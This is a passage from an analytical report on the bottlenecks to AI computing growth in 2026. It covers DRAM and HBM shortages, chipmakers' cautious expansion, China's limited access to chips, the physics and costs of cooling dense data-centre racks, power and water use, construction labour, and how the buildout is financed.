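TrendForce's main case assumes that factories increase output while demand weakens. According to 聯合新聞網's *需求能見度低、供應鏈轉趨保守 集邦估DRAM合約價明年Q4反轉向下*, its reasons include tighter US policy on data centres after the midterm elections, a lack of power for sites planned for 2028, and the possibility that Nvidia will lend less to smaller cloud companies. A power shortage could thus end the memory shortage, because new servers can't run without electricity.

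Prices would still rise in the meantime. EconoTimes reports that TrendForce forecasts increases for 2027 of 5 to 10% in the first quarter, 3 to 8% in the second, and 0 to 5% in each of the last two quarters, which compound to between 8 and 31% over the year. Industry sources in Han (2026), *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, are more pessimistic, expecting supply from the leading manufacturers to shrink by 30 to 50% for two or three quarters and the gap to widen in 2027. This is hard to reconcile with TrendForce's view that total output is growing, unless the sources mean the memory left for customers without long-term contracts.

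Computing capacity would still grow even if a shortage lasted until 2030. SK Hynix expects the performance of AI infrastructure to increase about 20-fold by 2030, according to The Korea Times. That means growth of about 2.1 times a year from 2026, while new computing capacity has recently grown 2.5 times a year. If both rates measured the same thing, the difference would delay the largest training runs by about a year, as in the slower case for 2030 described earlier.

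### Why chipmakers expand cautiously

SK Hynix made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won ($62.1 billion) in the third quarter of 2026, about 80% of its revenue. It plans to spend at least 40 trillion won on capacity in 2026, up from about 30 trillion in 2025, according to *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026). Less than half of that quarter's profit could cover that minimum. The company also plans to return 100 trillion won to shareholders, though much of that money comes from gains on its stake in Kioxia, another chipmaker.

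A fall in demand recently hurt the company. South China Morning Post's *Nvidia supplier SK Hynix posts record profit* reports that it lost 1.8 trillion won in the same quarter of 2023. A memory factory costs almost as much to own when idle as when busy, so manufacturers keep producing in a slump and sell at very low prices. A plant ordered during a shortage may also open years later, at the same time as competitors' new plants.

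Long-term contracts reduce that risk. SK Hynix has agreements covering more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028, and Micron has contracted more than 75% of its deliveries for fiscal 2027. Kwak also expects future slumps to be milder because more memory chips are now designed for particular customers. But a customized chip is harder to sell to someone else if the customer cancels.

On 16 November 2026, Altman warned at an event held by the news company Semafor that many chip suppliers were planning around the same few buyers, according to Duprey's *Sam Altman Just Delivered a Warning to Investors* (2026). The Chinese financial news service 格隆汇's *奥特曼：芯片厂商在高估OpenAI需求* (2026) quotes him as saying that the industry long had essentially one supplier of AI chips, which could ask companies like OpenAI how much they expected to buy and use the answers to plan its factory orders. Now each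 of several suppliers assumes that OpenAI will buy all of its chips.

Suppose OpenAI needs a million accelerators and discusses orders of 600,000 with each of three suppliers. If all three prepare to deliver, they will have 1.8 million to sell. Memory manufacturers that add up the suppliers' forecasts will also expand capacity to supply 1.8 million. Duplicate applications inflate the queues for grid connections in the same way.

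Fakti.bg reports that Altman still saw chip supply lagging behind demand in the short term and the need for computing growing in the long term. But he was concerned that data centres can't open fast enough to use everything the chipmakers plan to build. OpenAI also negotiates with these suppliers, and a seller less sure of its future orders may accept a lower price.

Buyers face a similar risk. In The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei suggests OpenAI doesn't "really understand the risks"*, Amodei says that if his company ordered $1 trillion worth of computing for the end of 2027 and its revenue reached only $800 billion, it would go bankrupt. Smaller cloud companies have already borrowed heavily. CoreWeave, one of the largest of these, paid $846 million in interest in the third quarter of 2026. If such a customer fails, its long-term contracts may be worth little to the chipmaker.

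Investors have become nervous too. Duprey reports that Nvidia's shares fell by almost 29% in the month before Altman's remarks became news, and Ganglani reports that SK Hynix's shares were more than 50% below their mid-year peak in late October. SK Hynix had just postponed a share sale by its US subsidiary Solidigm because of market conditions. SK Hynix's profits can still pay for new factories, but managers who expect a slump will build fewer. Some of the shortage therefore comes from manufacturers choosing not to risk building too much, and customers could shorten it with firm orders or funding.

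### China has power but lacks chips

Chinese data centres face fewer limits on energy use than American ones and pay less for electricity, according to Tom's Hardware. Their main difficulty is getting chips. US export controls restrict China's access to advanced accelerators, HBM and lithography machines, so Chinese companies depend on domestic products, old stocks and smuggling.

Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 by Epoch AI's median estimate, a quarter as many as Nvidia. Because Huawei's chips are much slower, their combined computing power would equal that of only 880,000 Nvidia H100s, less than 4% of the total for Nvidia's chips that year.

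HBM is the main limit on that number. Epoch AI estimates that half of the 1.5 million chips will use a slower kind of memory made in China. Another 430,000 will use foreign HBM that Huawei had stockpiled or that smugglers brought in during 2025, and 80,000 will use newly smuggled HBM. Chinese factories will supply enough HBM for only about 240,000. Huawei has adapted by putting the slower memory in chips designed for prefill and saving its HBM for chips that produce the answers.

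Processors are also a problem. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, can't buy EUV machines, and a large share of the dies it makes for Huawei are defective. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, notes that SMIC has used only a small part of its capacity for AI chips because smaller phone processors are more profitable.

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had 170 MW of IT power and about 81,000 H100-equivalents in August 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That is about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt, compared with 1,180 at Colossus 2 in Memphis. With chips as efficient as those in Memphis, the same power would support about 200,000 H100-equivalents.

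Construction at Horinger has been reasonably fast. Work began in October 2023, the first building with AI chips opened in June 2025, and two more followed by August 2026. Epoch AI expects the site to reach 351 MW and 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. From August 2026 to then, the site's power would double, but its computing capacity would grow by only about three quarters. The last building would add only about 270 H100-equivalents per megawatt, apparently because Huawei's newer chips have smaller processor dies, which are easier for SMIC to make.

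Epoch AI's figures for this site, like those for the other sites it covers, are estimates. They depend on which chips are installed and assume that about 76% of the racks are in use, the reported rate for the surrounding district. The unused quarter is consistent with a chip shortage, but it could also be ordinary vacancy in a new development.

Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of the country's total computing. Trade records suggest that some of the chips came through Malaysia. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

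New US rules may close some of these routes and others that are still legal. The rules restrict advanced chips for data centres abroad that sell large amounts of computing to Chinese companies, and require chip factories to get a licence before making advanced processors for Chinese designers, 聯合新聞網 reports.

The memory shortage will come close to capping Huawei's computing output for the next few years, because Huawei can't legally buy the memory it lacks at any price. The shortage should ease as Chinese HBM production grows. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese suppliers in 2026, but only 11 times as much in 2028. By then, however, Nvidia's chips will do about 9 times as much computing per gigabyte of memory as Huawei's, up from nearly 3 times. Together, these two gaps (11 × 9) mean that Huawei would still produce only about 1% as much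 computing as Nvidia with Chinese memory alone. Huawei's processors would by then limit its output almost as much as its memory supply.

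## Does removing heat limit how large clusters can grow?

Removing heat makes large clusters more expensive and affects where developers can build them, but there is little sign that it caps their size. Nearly all the electricity becomes heat, so a cluster with 1 GW of IT power gives off about 1 GW of heat at full load. Developers can remove more heat by installing more of the same equipment. A gigawatt would need about 33 cooling towers like those at Google's Omaha building. Cooling each rack is harder, because more and more heat has to leave the same small space.

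### Why dense racks need liquid

A coolant carries heat away by getting warmer as it passes the chips:

heat removed (kW) = flow (kg per second) × heat capacity (kJ per kg per °C) × temperature rise (°C)

It takes about 1.0 kJ to warm a kilogram of air by one degree and 4.2 kJ to warm a kilogram of water. If a rack gives off 120 kW and the coolant warms by 10 degrees, removing the heat would take 12 kilograms (10 cubic metres) of air a second, or 2.9 kilograms (2.9 litres) of water a second. Air cooling therefore needs about 3,500 times the volume of coolant.

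The front of a rack measures about 1.3 square metres, so moving 10 cubic metres of air through it each second requires an average air speed of nearly 8 metres a second, and more in the narrow gaps between components. Fan power rises roughly with the cube of the airflow, so doubling the airflow takes about eight times the power. Letting the air warm by 20 degrees would halve the airflow needed, but the components at the back would sit in much hotter air.

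### From 40 kW racks to Kyber

The table applies the same formula, with a 10-degree rise, to successive generations of Nvidia racks.

| Rack | Power | Air per second | Water per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average existing rack | 8 kW | 0.7 m³ | 0.2 litres |
| Hopper | 40 kW | 3.3 m³ | 1.0 litres |
| Blackwell | 120 kW | 10 m³ | 2.9 litres |
| Vera Rubin | 227 kW | 19 m³ | 5.4 litres |
| Kyber, as announced in 2025 | 600 kW | 50 m³ | 14 litres |

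The figures for existing, Hopper and Blackwell racks come from AI researcher Jessie Dong, as reported by the Czech site Centrum.cz. The Vera Rubin figure is the cooling load in Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*. Vera Rubin racks were already running at Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Oracle Cloud in November 2026, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026).

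Hotter chips explain only part of the increase in rack power density. Between Hopper and Blackwell, Nvidia raised the power of each GPU by 75% and the power density of the rack by a factor of 3.4. Packing more GPUs into each rack accounts for the remaining factor of about two. Nvidia packs them closely because it links them with copper cables, which carry signals at the required speeds only a little over a metre. Optical links reach further, but Ian Buck, the head of Nvidia's data-centre business, told the trade publication DCD in March 2025 that they consumed half the power in an earlier Nvidia system.

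That month Nvidia announced the Kyber rack, which DCD reported would draw 600 kW and arrive in the second half of 2027. Both the power and the date are now uncertain. Nvidia showed a redesigned Kyber in March 2026 without restating its power. Lockwood, a supercomputer specialist, thought the redesign had halved the rack's GPU density and might have reduced its power to 300 kW. However, Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026), in *Nvidia*, describe a change from 72 blades with two GPUs each to 36 blades with four, which keeps the total at 144 GPUs.

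StorageReview's *NVIDIA Moves 800-VDC Power Architecture From Concept to Production* lists Nvidia's targets for rack power equipment as 145, 330 and 570 kW in successive generations, and eventually up to 1 MW. The 330 kW generation is meant for racks like Vera Rubin, but Supermicro sizes Vera Rubin's cooling at 227 kW, so the targets may include a generous margin. Builders planning for Kyber therefore have to allow for anything from about 300 to 600 kW.

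The date is also in dispute. In July 2026 SemiAnalysis said that Kyber had slipped to 2028, according to The News International's *Nvidia's next-generation AI servers reportedly delayed until 2028*. SemiAnalysis attributed the delay to a large circuit board inside the rack that is hard to manufacture, not to cooling. Nvidia denied the delay, according to *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact* (Tu, 2026). A week later Nvidia said its roadmap was intact but did not address Kyber, as Shilov (2026) pointed out in *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*.

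### Getting the heat outdoors

Most liquid-cooled racks use the cold plates described earlier, which are metal plates that sit on the chips. A coolant distribution unit pumps coolant through the plates and keeps it separate from the building's water loop, because dirt from that loop could clog the plates' narrow channels. Cold plates and other liquid cooling remove over 90% of the heat in a Blackwell rack, and fans remove the rest. The Kyber design that Nvidia showed in 2025 has no fans.

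Immersion cooling replaces the plates with a tank of liquid that doesn't conduct electricity, usually an oil or a synthetic fluid, and operators submerge whole servers in it. The liquid reaches every component, but it carries less heat per litre than water, and technicians have to lift a server out of the tank to repair it.

Air cooling still works for less dense racks. Nvidia sells an air-cooled server with eight Blackwell Ultra GPUs, and M Computers' *Advancements in AI Factory with NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra and Future Outlook* (2025) shows four of these servers in a rack that draws up to 60 kW. A water-cooled radiator in the rack's rear door can cool the air before it enters the room.

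Once the heat is in the building's water loop, operators have several ways to release it:

- **Dry coolers** blow outdoor air over pipes. They evaporate no water, but can cool the loop only to a few degrees above the outdoor temperature.
- **Evaporative towers** can cool the loop below the outdoor temperature in dry weather, because evaporation absorbs heat.
- **Chillers** work in almost any weather but use a lot of electricity. A chiller that uses 1 kWh to move 5 kWh of heat adds about 0.2 to the PUE.

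Warmer coolant reduces the need for chillers because heat flows unaided only from a warmer place to a cooler one. Suppose a dry cooler can bring water to within 7 °C of the outdoor temperature. If the servers need water at 20 °C, the dry cooler can supply it without a chiller only when the outdoor air is at 13 °C or below. If the servers can use water at 45 °C, that limit rises to 38 °C, which covers nearly every hour of the year in most places.

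Nvidia designed the Vera Rubin rack to be cooled with water at 45 °C. The company says this saves fan and chiller energy and lets sites use dry coolers and very little water. Its 250 MW reference design uses dry coolers and produces no blowdown, the mineral-rich water that operators drain from evaporative towers. These are Nvidia's design claims, not measurements from working sites. Some parts of a data centre need cooler air than the GPUs do, so a site with 45 °C coolant may still have a few chillers.

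### Saving water or saving electricity

Evaporating a litre of water absorbs about 0.67 kWh of heat, so a site that removed all its heat this way would evaporate about 1.5 litres per kWh. At 1 GW, that is 36 million litres a day, roughly what 31,000 US households use at home. The site would also need water to replace blowdown, which is water drained from the cooling system to limit mineral buildup.

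A site can avoid most of that by running chillers that release heat to the air, but it then needs more electricity. The example below assumes a site with a 130 MW grid connection running at full load all year, and uses assumed PUE values chosen to show the trade-off.

| Cooling method | PUE | Power left for computing | Water evaporated per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air-cooled chillers | 1.30 | 100 MW | almost none |
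| Evaporative towers | 1.15 | 113 MW | 1.5 billion litres |
| Dry coolers with warm coolant | 1.15 | 113 MW | almost none |

Where power is scarce, the main drawback of chillers is that they use power the site could otherwise spend on computing, 13 MW in this example. Evaporative towers free up that power but use water. Dry coolers avoid both problems if they can match the towers' PUE, which depends on the climate and on how warm the coolant can be.

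Operators report their water use as water usage effectiveness (WUE), the litres used on site per kWh of computing electricity. Amazon Web Services (AWS) reported 0.15 for 2024, a tenth of what full evaporation would need, which suggests that outdoor air removes most of its heat. Koomey's *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency* compared the published averages of the twenty largest operators. AWS had the lowest WUE, while Meta did best on WUE and PUE together. AWS paid for the study, which states that its authors kept full control of the analysis.

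The ranking is approximate because some operators count all the water they withdraw, others count only the water they consume, and seven of the twenty publish no WUE. The averages can also hide a site that uses a lot of water in a dry region.

WUE leaves out the water used by power plants, which can be substantial. Epoch AI's estimate for training Grok 4, which includes some of that water, works out to about 2.4 litres per kWh. Running chillers to save water on site can therefore move some of the water use to a power plant, possibly in another river basin.

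### How efficient are working data centres?

The average PUE in Uptime Institute's annual survey fell from 2.50 in 2007 to 1.65 in 2014, but has fallen only slowly since. *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 1.52. Operators made the cheap improvements first, such as keeping hot and cold air apart and letting rooms run warmer. Most later progress has come from new buildings, while many old ones remain in use.

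That average gives a small server room the same weight as a giant campus, so it is a poor guide to frontier clusters. Respondents' largest sites averaged 1.45, and Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026) reports that new large facilities routinely achieve 1.3 or lower. Google reported an average of 1.09 across its data centres for 2024, and AWS reported 1.15. The Berkeley team's modelled figure of 1.145 for AI facilities is consistent with these.

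At a PUE of 1.15, even perfect cooling and electrical equipment would free only 13% of a site's power. Nvidia says about 30% of power is lost before it reaches the GPUs, but that figure counts losses from the power station onward, including transmission losses and conversion losses inside the rack, which PUE leaves out.

### What could hold up a larger cluster

Heat could slow growth at four points: the chip, old buildings, equipment supply and the local water system.

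When a Blackwell accelerator runs at 1,000 watts, its two dies give off around 60 watts of heat per square centimetre, eight times as much as a kitchen hotplate. Chips have become harder to cool since the mid-2000s, when their power per unit of area began to rise as transistors shrank.

Suppose a chip with a cold plate runs 3 degrees hotter than its coolant for every 100 watts. At 1,000 watts with 45 °C water, it reaches 75 °C. At 2,000 watts it would reach 105 °C, too hot for most chips. Keeping it at 75 °C would take 15 °C water, so the operator would need chillers again for much of the year. Better cold plates and faster flow can delay this. Nvidia has nearly doubled the coolant flow in Vera Rubin, about what the formula requires for a rack that gives off 1.9 times as much heat as a Blackwell rack.

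Heat density limits how much computing fits on one chip or in one rack, but a cluster can grow by adding more chips and racks. A 1 GW cluster needs about 1,700 racks at 600 kW, 8,300 at 120 kW or 16,700 at 60 kW, and gives off the same total heat in each case. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told DCD that it isn't necessary to put everything in one rack. Nvidia also plans to sell Rubin Ultra, the GPU meant for the Kyber rack, in its older 72-GPU rack, according to Patel and colleagues. More racks take up more floor space and need links that are longer, slower or less power-efficient, so the main drawback of avoiding dense racks is lower performance.

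**Old buildings** are a firmer obstacle. In Uptime's 2026 survey, 76% of operators had no rack of 30 kW or more, and 27% of respondents worked in data centres over 15 years old. A hall with power and cooling for 1,000 racks at 8 kW could run only 66 at 120 kW, leaving most of the floor empty. It would also need pipes for liquid cooling. Donnellan and colleagues note that major upgrades to old sites can be costly or impossible without interrupting service.

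NVIDIA's *Why Scaling AI Compute Performance Requires a New Power Architecture* describes power racks meant to fit into existing buildings without changes to their electrical systems. Those buildings would still need enough cooling to remove the heat. This matters less for the largest training clusters, which are mostly in new buildings, than for inference, where companies may want to use sites they already have near their customers.

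**Equipment supply** can delay a site. The share of operators who said their management was very concerned about supply-chain disruption rose by eight percentage points in a year, though the survey doesn't separate cooling equipment from transformers and switchgear. Manufacturers also had little warning of the move to 120 kW racks, which Buck called a scramble. Nvidia now publishes its plans years ahead so that suppliers will invest in parts they once made only for individual supercomputers. A determined buyer can still move fast. xAI built Colossus 1, including its cooling, in about four months.

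Cooling also seems too small a part of the budget for a rise in its price to stop a project. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a gigawatt of server power cost $44 billion to build, including $14 billion for everything except IT hardware, such as electrical equipment, buildings, labour and land. If cooling took a quarter of the $14 billion, doubling its price would raise the total by 8%.

**Local water shortages** can rule out evaporative towers at a site, even one with plenty of power. The developer can then use dry coolers or chillers, or build elsewhere. This is hardest in hot regions, where efficient cooling without chillers is not yet practical everywhere. Uptime expects more construction in deserts and the subtropics. Without enough water for evaporative cooling, a cluster there would cost more to run or get less computing from the same grid connection, but the shortage alone would not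 prevent it from being built.

### When cooling fails

Dense racks leave operators little time to react to a cooling failure. If a 120 kW rack holds 20 litres of water and the pumps stop, the water warms by about 1.4°C a second, or 10°C in 7 seconds. The metal absorbs some of the heat and the chips can slow down to produce less, but the pumps still need backup power as much as the servers do.

Cooling failures have disrupted ordinary data centres. In July 2022, during Britain's first 40-degree heat, they took parts of Google's and Oracle's cloud data centres in London offline. In November 2025, a cooling failure at a data centre near Chicago stopped trading at CME Group, a large futures exchange, for about ten hours. Such failures are much less common than electrical ones. Power problems caused 56% of impactful outages in Uptime's 2026 survey, and no other cause accounted for more than 13%.

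Overheating has also affected the design of AI racks. In November 2024 the technology news site The Information reported that Blackwell GPUs were overheating in 72-GPU racks and that Nvidia had asked suppliers to change the design several times. Customers worried that their new data centres would open late, but the racks were shipping in volume the following year.

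## Which input is scarcest now?

In late 2026, memory is probably the scarcest input for AI computing worldwide, but individual American sites are more often waiting for power or construction. People in the industry also name skilled labour and money. Their answers depend on the company, region and period they have in mind, and sometimes on what they sell.

### Who names which input

Sam Altman has named several constraints. In September 2025 he said electricity was the industry's biggest challenge, according to Quartz's *Altman says concerns over OpenAI’s fast growth are 'natural'*. Around 1 November 2026 he called the memory market "very supply constrained", The Indian Express reported. About two weeks later he warned chipmakers that data centres could not open fast enough to use all the chips they planned to make.

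The academics interviewed in Live Science's *Computing power is no longer the AI bottleneck* also consider electricity the scarcest input, but they describe a local shortage. Juan Arismendi-Zambrano of University College Dublin blames data-center campuses that grow faster than the grid around them. Sampsa Samila of IESE Business School in Barcelona thinks there is enough energy overall, but too little dependable capacity where and when it is needed.

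Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis expects processors and memory to be the limit by 2030. He thinks the United States can add 20 GW of power a year without much trouble, according to *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, a summary of his views. Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, says demand for her company's AI racks exceeds supply.

The consultancy PwC argues in *The real risk to the AI economy* that labour is the scarcest input. The Information called capital the primary bottleneck when introducing a panel of executives from three smaller cloud companies, Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda.

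Many of these speakers have a commercial interest in the answer:

| Who | Input named | Interest |
|---|---|---|
| Altman | Power, later memory and data centres | OpenAI buys computing and gains if suppliers expand |
| SK Hynix and AMD | Memory and AI chips | They sell them, and customers who fear a shortage order early |
| PwC | Skilled labour | It sells advice to companies |
| Smaller cloud companies | Money | They need to borrow it |
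| Academics in Live Science | Local power | None apparent |

A power shortage can also help chip sellers. Nvidia's Jensen Huang promotes his chips by how much work they do per watt, which is a stronger selling point when power is short, as TechRadar's *Could data center growth halt by 2030?* notes.

### The chips Microsoft could not plug in

The clearest public report of idle equipment came from Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive. According to Techzine's *Satya Nadella*, he was asked on a podcast in late 2025 about the chance of a computing surplus in the next two to three years. He replied that the biggest problem was power, and finishing buildings near it fast enough. Otherwise a company might have chips "sitting in inventory that I can't plug in", which he said was already his problem. He said he lacked "warm shells", which Tom's Hardware explains are empty buildings with power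 and other necessities in place.

Headlines about Microsoft running out of electricity therefore simplified Nadella's statement. A shell can be late because of its grid connection, its transformers or its builders, and he did not say which. He also did not say how many chips were idle or, as Redmond Magazine (2025) points out, which data centres were affected. Microsoft had slowed construction earlier that year. Redmond Magazine suggests that a lack of power was the reason, but the slowdown may itself have caused some of the shortage of shells. The answer also suited Microsoft, because investors worried about a surplus would rather hear that chips are idle for lack of buildings than for lack of customers.

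Even so, the statement is good evidence, because companies have a strong reason to avoid idle chips, which waste about half a billion dollars a month at a 1 GW site. If the site is ready before the chips arrive, only the buildings and electrical systems sit idle. They cost $14 billion, or about $78 million a month spread over fifteen years. A company would therefore much rather finish the site early, and if it has chips but nowhere to install them, it has probably met unexpected delays.

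There seems to be no equally direct report of a powered site standing empty for lack of chips or memory. The unused racks in the district around Huawei's Horinger site come closest, though they could just be ordinary vacancy. Suppliers have sold much of their 2027 output in advance, so a developer that finished early might struggle to fill its halls. But a large operator short of chips can move the ones it has to whichever site is ready, or slow work on its next building, in which case outsiders would see no empty hall.

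Roughly half of the US data centres due to open were facing delays or cancellation in April 2026, with electrical parts in short supply, according to reports cited in Tangermann's *OpenAI's Latest Thing It's Bragging About Is Actually Kind of Sad*. That figure combines late projects with abandoned ones. The causes also vary widely. The Information describes a Chinese transformer that needed rebuilding, a fibre installation that flooded an aquifer and a gas pipeline with no spare capacity.

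### Could power halt growth by 2030?

In June 2026 the business research firm Gartner (2026) forecast that data centres worldwide would use 565 TWh that year and over 1,200 TWh by 2030. This implies that consumption will grow by about 21% a year from 2026 to 2030, only a little slower than the 26% Gartner expects in 2026. Gartner also said grid supply would be insufficient for future construction. It did not predict that growth would stop, although TechRadar reported the supply shortfall as a warning that growth could come to "a grinding halt by 2030".

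The claim of a power shortage rests on a forecast of demand. Gartner expects AI servers to use 175 TWh in 2026, up from 95 TWh in 2025, and 258 TWh in 2027, when it expects them to use more than conventional servers. Its announcement includes no estimate of how much power grids could supply by 2030, so readers cannot calculate from it how large the shortage would be or when it would begin.

Data centres can use 1,200 TWh in 2030 only if that much electricity is generated, on the grid or on site. Tom's Hardware reports that the forecast allows for parts shortages and for delayed or cancelled projects, which suggests that Gartner expects data centres to use that much in practice. If so, a power shortage would hold back some projects, but total consumption would still more than double.

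In November 2024, Gartner (2024) predicted that power shortages would limit the growth of new data centres from 2026, and that 40% of existing AI data centres would face power constraints by 2027. It now considers AI capacity constrained by power, yet it has raised its forecast of data centres' electricity demand. Gartner (2025) expected demand to double between 2025 and 2030, while its June 2026 forecast is for 2.7-fold growth. So far Gartner's evidence fits a shortage that causes delays and higher costs.

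### Electricians and other trades

Electricians are the workers data centres need most. Electrical work makes up about half of the job once the ground is ready, according to Construction Executive. Scripps News' *AI data center boom fueling a construction worker crunch* reports on a 2026 survey by the Associated General Contractors of America (AGC) and a training organisation. In it, 58% of construction firms said data centres had increased competition for workers, and 36% said they had made jobs harder to fill. AGC (2026) found that worker shortages were the top reason for construction delays. The survey covers every kind of construction, so it does not show how many AI sites opened late for lack of workers.

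Data centres can usually outbid other employers for construction workers. Skillit, a hiring platform, finds that they pay about 32% more than other construction projects. If wages made up $5 billion of the $44 billion that Epoch AI estimates for a gigawatt of server power, paying 32% more would add $1.6 billion, or less than 4%, to the total cost. A finished site would lose about as much if its chips sat idle for three months.

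Much of the delay therefore falls on other builders. In Abilene, Texas, home of OpenAI's Stargate campus, the homebuilder Gene Lantrip told The Texas Tribune that his houses now take two months longer to build. One company there lost 42 workers in a single day, according to *Construction Labor Shortage Deepens as Data Centers Outbid Locals*, Under30CEO's summary of CNBC reporting. Building costs in Pittsburgh, Baltimore and Dallas have risen by over 7% in a year, compared with 3.9% nationally, according to Oxford Economics.

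Nationally, the shortage looks less severe. Associated Builders and Contractors, another trade group, estimated that the industry needed 349,000 net new workers in 2026, its lowest figure since 2021, according to ENR's *Construction’s Labor ‘Relief’ Masks Structural Risk as Demand Cools*. The main reason was weak demand for buildings other than data centres. Bisnow's *Data Centers, Immigration Action Add To Construction Labor Shortage* reports that only 13% of the group's members had data-centre contracts. If other construction recovers, data-centre developers will have to pay more for workers or wait longer for them.

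Training more electricians will not help much within a year. PwC notes that an apprenticeship takes four years, while the largest cloud companies want power in 18 months, and argues that no amount of capital can change this. Money cannot quickly increase the number of qualified electricians, but higher pay still determines where they work. Over five years, the number can grow. Meta, for example, is putting $115 million into a training academy with Associated Builders and Contractors. Retirements work against this, since nearly one in five electricians is over 55, and Fortune (2026) reports that the US immigration crackdown has largely cut off a traditional source of workers.

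### Can the companies keep paying?

In June 2026 Isabel Juniewicz of Epoch AI found that combined spending on property and equipment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle had grown by about 70% a year since the second quarter of 2023, while the cash their businesses generate had grown by about 23% a year. If both trends continued, the spending would exceed the cash generated around the third quarter of 2026.

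The date differs widely by company. Oracle had already passed that point and Amazon was reaching it, while Alphabet would follow in early 2027, Meta later that year and Microsoft in 2028. Amazon had $1.2 billion left after capital spending in the year to March 2026, down from about $26 billion a year earlier, according to The Next Web (2026). Juniewicz found that the combined crossover could fall anywhere from the second to the fourth quarter, depending on the starting date used to fit the cash-flow trend. Her projection also does not model how much extra cash the new data centres might bring in.

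A company that passes this point can still spend savings, borrow or sell shares, but its growth then depends more on investors' confidence. The Decoder reports that Alphabet had already raised $85 billion by selling shares. All five companies were profitable, partly because accountants spread the cost of equipment over its life. A company that buys $50 billion of servers expected to last five years spends the cash at once, but its profit falls by only $10 billion a year.

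Anthropic tested that confidence in November 2025, when it announced a $50 billion building plan while its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Campbell Hutcheson, in Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan, much of which investors had arranged before Anthropic's revenue surged in 2026.

Most of it, $34.5 billion, pays for over 1 GW of Google's TPUs. Investors lend to a company created for this purpose, which buys the equipment, leases it to Anthropic for five years and uses the lease payments to repay the debt. Broadcom has agreed to cover losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion. The other $4.5 billion has no such protection and pays 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on the largest protected part, worth $24 billion. Paying 8.5% on that part too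 would cost another $660 million a year, which is small compared with Anthropic's annualised revenue of more than $47 billion by May 2026. But investors might not have lent so much without Broadcom's backing.

A further $15.2 billion pays for buildings with 1.43 GW of IT power at five sites. Google has promised to cover part of the losses if Fluidstack, which rents the buildings for Anthropic's use, stops paying. Hutcheson concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. His study also supports the view that power and buildings are the limit, because Anthropic and Fluidstack had to work with several developers that already controlled scarce grid connections and permits.

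One company's success is limited evidence, though, and most of the TPU loan depends on Broadcom, which also profits from the AI boom. If demand for AI fell sharply, it could lose chip sales just when it had to cover Anthropic's debts.

Smaller providers already find money harder to get. CoreWeave plans capital spending of $37 billion to $39 billion in 2026. Its third-quarter interest bill exceeded its net loss, which Fakti.bg gives as $709 billion, evidently meaning million. Michael Intrator, its chief executive, says there is a limit to what the company will pay to expand. Net debt at IREN, another provider, rose from $216 million to $4.43 billion, and the company's shares fell by 42% in a month.

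### Why the answer changes

Some signs of shortage do not identify the missing input. Anthropic's servers could not keep up with demand in the spring of 2026, and paying customers ran into usage limits and outages, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). More power, chips or buildings might each have helped. Other signs are more specific:

| When | Where | Sign | Likely scarce input |
|---|---|---|---|
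| 2025 | PJM | Payments for available power plants rose nearly sevenfold | Power |
| Late 2025 | Microsoft | Chips it could not plug in | Finished buildings with power |
| April to December 2026 | Worldwide | DRAM contract prices on course to triple | Memory |
| August 2026 | Texas | The governor halted connection approvals | Grid connections |
| Third quarter of 2026 | CoreWeave | Interest exceeded its net loss | Money |

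Memory is the strongest candidate worldwide because its price has risen much faster than wages or building costs, and buyers everywhere compete for the same supply. PJM's payments rose more, but they affected one region, and developers can build elsewhere. Georgia overtook Northern Virginia as the busiest US market for data-centre construction in June 2026, according to AJC's *Data center build-out creates new stress test for Georgia construction firms* (2026). Texas may become harder to build in because Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa wants to pause approvals until new rules are in place, according to Under30CEO. In China, the main shortage is of chips.

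Chips and powered buildings also seem closely matched, so a modest delay in either can make it the bottleneck. At Colossus 2's efficiency, the chips Nvidia makes in 2026 would need about 20 GW of IT power, or 23 GW with a PUE of 1.2. Gartner expects data centres' power demand to rise by 28 GW that year, almost all of it for AI. That would leave about 5 GW for other designers' chips. The comparison is rough because operators install many chips months after Nvidia makes them and retire some older ones.

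Over one year, companies mostly compete for what existing factories, power plants and electricians can provide. Over five years, suppliers can expand, so the scarcest input will be the one whose supply grows most slowly relative to demand. Forecasts for 2030 conflict. SK Hynix expects memory to stay scarce until the end of that year, while Gartner expects grids to fall short.

Money could also become a tighter limit over five years than over one. Investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking reached 1.4% of US GDP in early 2026, twice its earlier share, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If it grew by 70% a year for three more years while the economy grew by 5%, it would reach about 6%. Analysts expect slower growth. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows the largest cloud companies' spending rising from $777 billion in 2026 to about $1.1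 trillion in 2027, then staying between $1.1 and $1.2 trillion until 2030. With spending nearly flat, the computing capacity added each year would grow only about as fast as computing became cheaper. But analysts have struggled to predict this spending even a few months ahead. Their consensus for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July.

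## Would a shortage slow frontier training, or only wider use?

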